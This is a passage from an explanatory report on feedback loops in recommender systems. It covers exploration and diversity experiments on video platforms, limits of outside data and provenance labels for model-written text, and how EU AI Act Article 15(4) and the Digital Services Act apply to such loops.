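Exploration changes what the system shows, so it can supply the records that reweighting lacks. Its benefits are hard to compare with its drawbacks in an ordinary experiment, where some users get exploratory recommendations and others don't, because both groups usually draw on the same pool of videos. If the first group discovers a good new video, the recommender soon offers it to the second group too, which benefits without having received the exploratory recommendations that failed.

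*Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a Google experiment on a short-video platform with billions of users. The researchers divided the videos as well as the users, so that discoveries in one group could not reach the other. In the treatment group, the recommender reserved some places for videos that were new or had received few positive reactions. After a video passed a set number of positive reactions, it no longer qualified for these places and had to compete with the rest. The researchers then counted how many videos went on to succeed without this help.

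| Further positive reactions | Time allowed | Increase in the number of videos that reached this level |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 days | 119% |
| 1,000 | 7 days | 58.5% |
| 10,000 | 3 months | 48% |
| 1 million | 3 months | 51% |
| 10 million | 3 months | 54% |

The ordinary recommender had evidently been missing future hits as well as videos with a small audience. Some of the gain came from creators, because those in the treatment group made more videos that succeeded.

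The system chose exploratory videos that resembled what each user had watched before, so it learned a lot about new videos but much less about whether, for example, a jazz fan might like cookery. Collecting more varied data about items does not necessarily broaden what a system learns about each person.

In a second test, Su and colleagues ranked each video by a score drawn at random from the model's plausible scores for it, so videos with uncertain scores sometimes rose to the top. Over six weeks, users reacted positively to 1.25 percent more topics, or one extra topic for someone who had 80. The number of satisfied daily users also rose, although a model estimated their satisfaction by predicting how they would answer a survey.

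*Item-centric Exploration for Cold Start Problem* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a live test of more selective exploration on a large short-video service. A filter withholds a new video from a user if the predicted chance of satisfying that user is more than two standard deviations below the video's average satisfaction rate. The filter is lenient at first because the average is uncertain. If a video has satisfied 6 of its first 10 viewers, and the system began by treating every rate as equally likely, the cutoff is 31 percent. The cutoff rises to 57 percent once the video has satisfied 600 of 1,000 viewers.

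The filter reduced exploratory displays by 20 percent, yet the pool of videos that the main recommender could use grew by 10 percent. Two measures of user satisfaction rose by 50 and 40 percent. Some increase was to be expected, since the filter removes displays that the model predicts will go badly.

But the filter relies on the model's predictions. If the model underestimates how much a group of people would like a video, the filter blocks the displays that could correct the mistake. Wang and colleagues found that the predictions were somewhat inaccurate when predicted satisfaction was very low, but saw no harm to the filter's performance. They could check the predictions only for videos that people had seen.

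Exploration is harder to justify where mistakes do serious harm. A lender could randomly approve one in 50 of the applicants it would otherwise reject, and weight their records by 50. It would learn whether it had misjudged them, but some would default and might end up worse off than if the lender had refused them.

### Diversity rules in ranking

A diversity rule also changes what the system shows, but it requires variety even when the system has nothing left to learn. Suppose the news service guarantees each topic at least 5 percent of the page. After 100 rounds, sport fills 85 percent of the page instead of nearly all of it, and the service gets 29.7 clicks per hundred stories instead of 30. But the service can detect the rise in clicks when the health scare comes. If each topic's chance of being shown is the same for every reader, the rule also caps the weights at 20, because that chance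 is never below 0.05.

The rule only protects the categories it names. A page with plenty of football meets the minimum for sport even if chess has disappeared. Diversifying each person's page may also do little to spread demand across the catalogue. A shop could diversify every page by adding the same few bestsellers from other departments. Demand would then concentrate on fewer products, as it did in the online shop modelled in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*. Barlacchi and colleagues leave to future work the design of recommenders that protect diversity both on each page and across the catalogue.

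The YouTube experiment by Haroon and colleagues is one of the few live tests of something similar. It found that people did not simply ignore the added variety, but it did not show whether the recommender's training data became more varied.

### When variety serves people badly

Someone who opens a music app to hear jazz may not want anything else. Each exploratory song replaces one the listener would probably have enjoyed more, and the listener never agreed to help improve the service.

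Some evidence supports this objection. Su and colleagues acknowledge that less certain recommendations often reduce engagement in the short term. Wang and colleagues tested a filter that improved satisfaction by cutting exploration, so the service had probably been showing many new videos to the wrong people. In the comics experiment, daily readers gave higher ratings when they saw one series repeatedly, although that result was weak.

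Su and colleagues also tested the effect of reducing variety by hiding a random share of the platform's videos from each user in a treatment group for four weeks. The number of satisfied daily users fell, and the loss grew over time and was larger when more videos were hidden. This shows that people benefit from a large catalogue, but it does not show that they benefit from being recommended unfamiliar videos. Su and colleagues caution that the benefit may level off as the catalogue grows.

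*Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (2026) uses stored records of film ratings and music listening to study how increasing exploration affects users. It suggests that users may find novelty more tiring in music, where the dataset's catalogue is much larger and changes more. But stored records don't contain people's reactions to recommendations they never received, so a service would still need a live test to learn how much exploration its users tolerate.

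Such a test would also need to run long enough for a change to have an effect. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025), written by the builders of a news recommender called POPROX, notes that little or no published research follows users' experience of recommenders over time. We therefore don't know how long an effect takes to appear, or whether people who dislike added variety at first come to appreciate it.

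Higher engagement doesn't settle the question either. The Chinese video platform's bedtime campaign increased people's use of the service during the hours when it urged them to sleep.

### Data gathered independently

A service can also reduce closure directly by collecting evidence that its own choices did not select. The news service could survey a panel of readers recruited elsewhere, and a lender could buy records of how applicants it rejected repaid other lenders. However, people who answer surveys may differ from those who don't, and if every lender uses a similar model, they all reject the same applicants and nobody has repayment records for them.

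POPROX regularly surveys its users, which gives it some information about people who read the news but rarely click. Surveys can also cover things that clicks don't measure, such as whether the service helps people develop new interests. But the users are unpaid volunteers, so the researchers have to limit how much they ask.

Outside information also has to be relevant to the mistake. Wu and colleagues had a language model repeatedly revise its own fixes for two real software bugs, without seeing the tests used to grade them. The fixes stopped improving when they passed 14 percent of the tests for one bug and 40 percent for the other. Generic feedback changed the code considerably but didn't improve the results. Error reports raised the first score to 47 percent but only sometimes helped with the second bug. When the researchers explained the second bug's cause, the model fixed it completely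 in all five runs.

These bugs are not a representative sample, because the researchers chose them partly by checking whether feedback made an informative difference.

A second experiment varied the amount of outside information. A game-playing agent had to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal, and it still failed every time after another 100,000 steps of practice. Training on 1,000 examples of expert play did not change its success rate. With 20,000 examples, the rate rose to 70 percent, and it was still 66 percent after another 100,000 steps of ordinary practice. A small amount of outside data may therefore not help, even if it is correct and relevant.

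### Records of what models wrote

Developers of language models need to know which text came from people. *Provenance records* track where each item came from, including whether a model wrote it, which version, and what sources it used. Developers can use these records when choosing training data, and search tools can use them when choosing documents.

In the earlier wiki example, such records would let the assistant give its own old answers less weight. If five pages all copied one answer, it could count them as one source. The records would also help developers keep the original human-written data that limits model collapse. Labeling text when a model produces it takes a company little effort, but reconstructing the origin of old documents is much harder.

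Labels for machine-written pages on the open web will be incomplete. Suppose models wrote 30 of every 100 pages, and half of those pages carry a mark that software can read. Removing the marked pages leaves 15 machine-written pages among 85, or about 18 percent. Labels also don't identify pages that people wrote after adopting a chatbot's opinion.

The EU AI Act requires providers of generative systems to mark their output in a machine-readable way. The 2026 amendment, whose official text appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives providers of systems on the market before 2 August 2026 until 2 December 2026 to comply. Developers could use the marks to protect training data, although the rule was not designed for that purpose.

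### What Article 15(4) of the AI Act requires

According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, the AI Act also requires high-risk systems that keep learning after release to be designed to remove, or reduce "as far as possible", the risk that possibly biased outputs will influence their later inputs. Providers must address any such feedback loops with "appropriate mitigation measures".

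The paragraph does not require exploration, reweighting or any other particular method. It also describes the problem as biased outputs. In the news example, the service's click log is accurate, but its loop still removes three topics, so it is unclear whether a similar loop in a high-risk system would count as producing biased outputs.

The phrase "continue to learn" is also ambiguous. It clearly covers a model that updates itself after every case, but it may not cover one that its maker retrains and reinstalls every few months, or an assistant with fixed weights that reads its own saved notes. A broader sentence in the same paragraph requires all high-risk systems, whether or not they learn after release, to be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies, particularly those that arise from interaction with people or other systems.

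Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, explain that these duties fall on providers of high-risk systems. These systems include AI used in certain products, such as medical devices, and AI that poses a significant risk in areas like education, employment and law enforcement. Models used to assess creditworthiness or university applications can be high-risk.

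Most systems that recommend news, music or videos fall outside this list, but one that ranks job applicants could be covered. Software that predicts only where crime will happen may also fall outside it, because its law enforcement entries mainly concern assessments of individual people. If so, Article 15(4) would not apply to one of the best-studied feedback loops.

### When the duties apply

The amendment postponed the duties in Article 15 without changing them. They apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their area of use, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because they are part of regulated products.

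There are several exceptions:

- Systems already on the market before the relevant date are covered only if their design later changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.
- The Commission may limit the duties for some products if other EU law protects people at least as well. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify which.
- Machinery has moved to a group of products to which Article 15 does not directly apply.

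The first exception matters for systems that keep learning. A lender's model released in November 2027 might update its parameters every night for years without a significant change to its design. The amendment does not specify whether those nightly updates would make the law apply to it.

The amendment also permits some organisations to use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". This permission extends, under strict conditions, to systems that are not high-risk, but it does not require organisations to look for bias.

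Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail that Article 15 lacks. If a provider follows a standard that the European Commission has approved and listed in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that its system complies with the requirements the standard covers. Nolte and colleagues report that the Commission originally asked for these standards by 30 April 2025. According to its *General FAQ*, the Commission expects the first standards in 2026 and will then review them.

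A standard on quality management has already appeared, according to a list from Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site. Work on robustness is less advanced. The project page for *AI trustworthiness framework* at DIN, the German standards institute, shows that work on a joint standard for accuracy and robustness began in May 2025. DIN also lists a separate robustness standard, begun only on 4 August 2026. Providers may therefore have little time between the final standard and the first deadline.

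### What the Digital Services Act asks of platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act still applies to large recommenders that Article 15 doesn't cover. Online platforms, except those run by small companies, must explain the main criteria their recommenders use. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess each year whether their systems create serious risks, for example to media pluralism, public debate or children, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. Those steps can include changing the recommender.

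The law does not name narrow training data as a risk. A platform might consider it when assessing media pluralism, but could also examine only what users see and overlook what its model no longer learns.

The largest platforms must also offer at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone. This lets users avoid personalised recommendations but does not necessarily break the loop. A list of the most popular videos can meet the requirement, but in the simulations by Chaney and colleagues, ranking by popularity made users' choices more alike than any other common method did. A chronological feed avoids that problem, but on X it still included posts from accounts that people had followed because of the algorithm.
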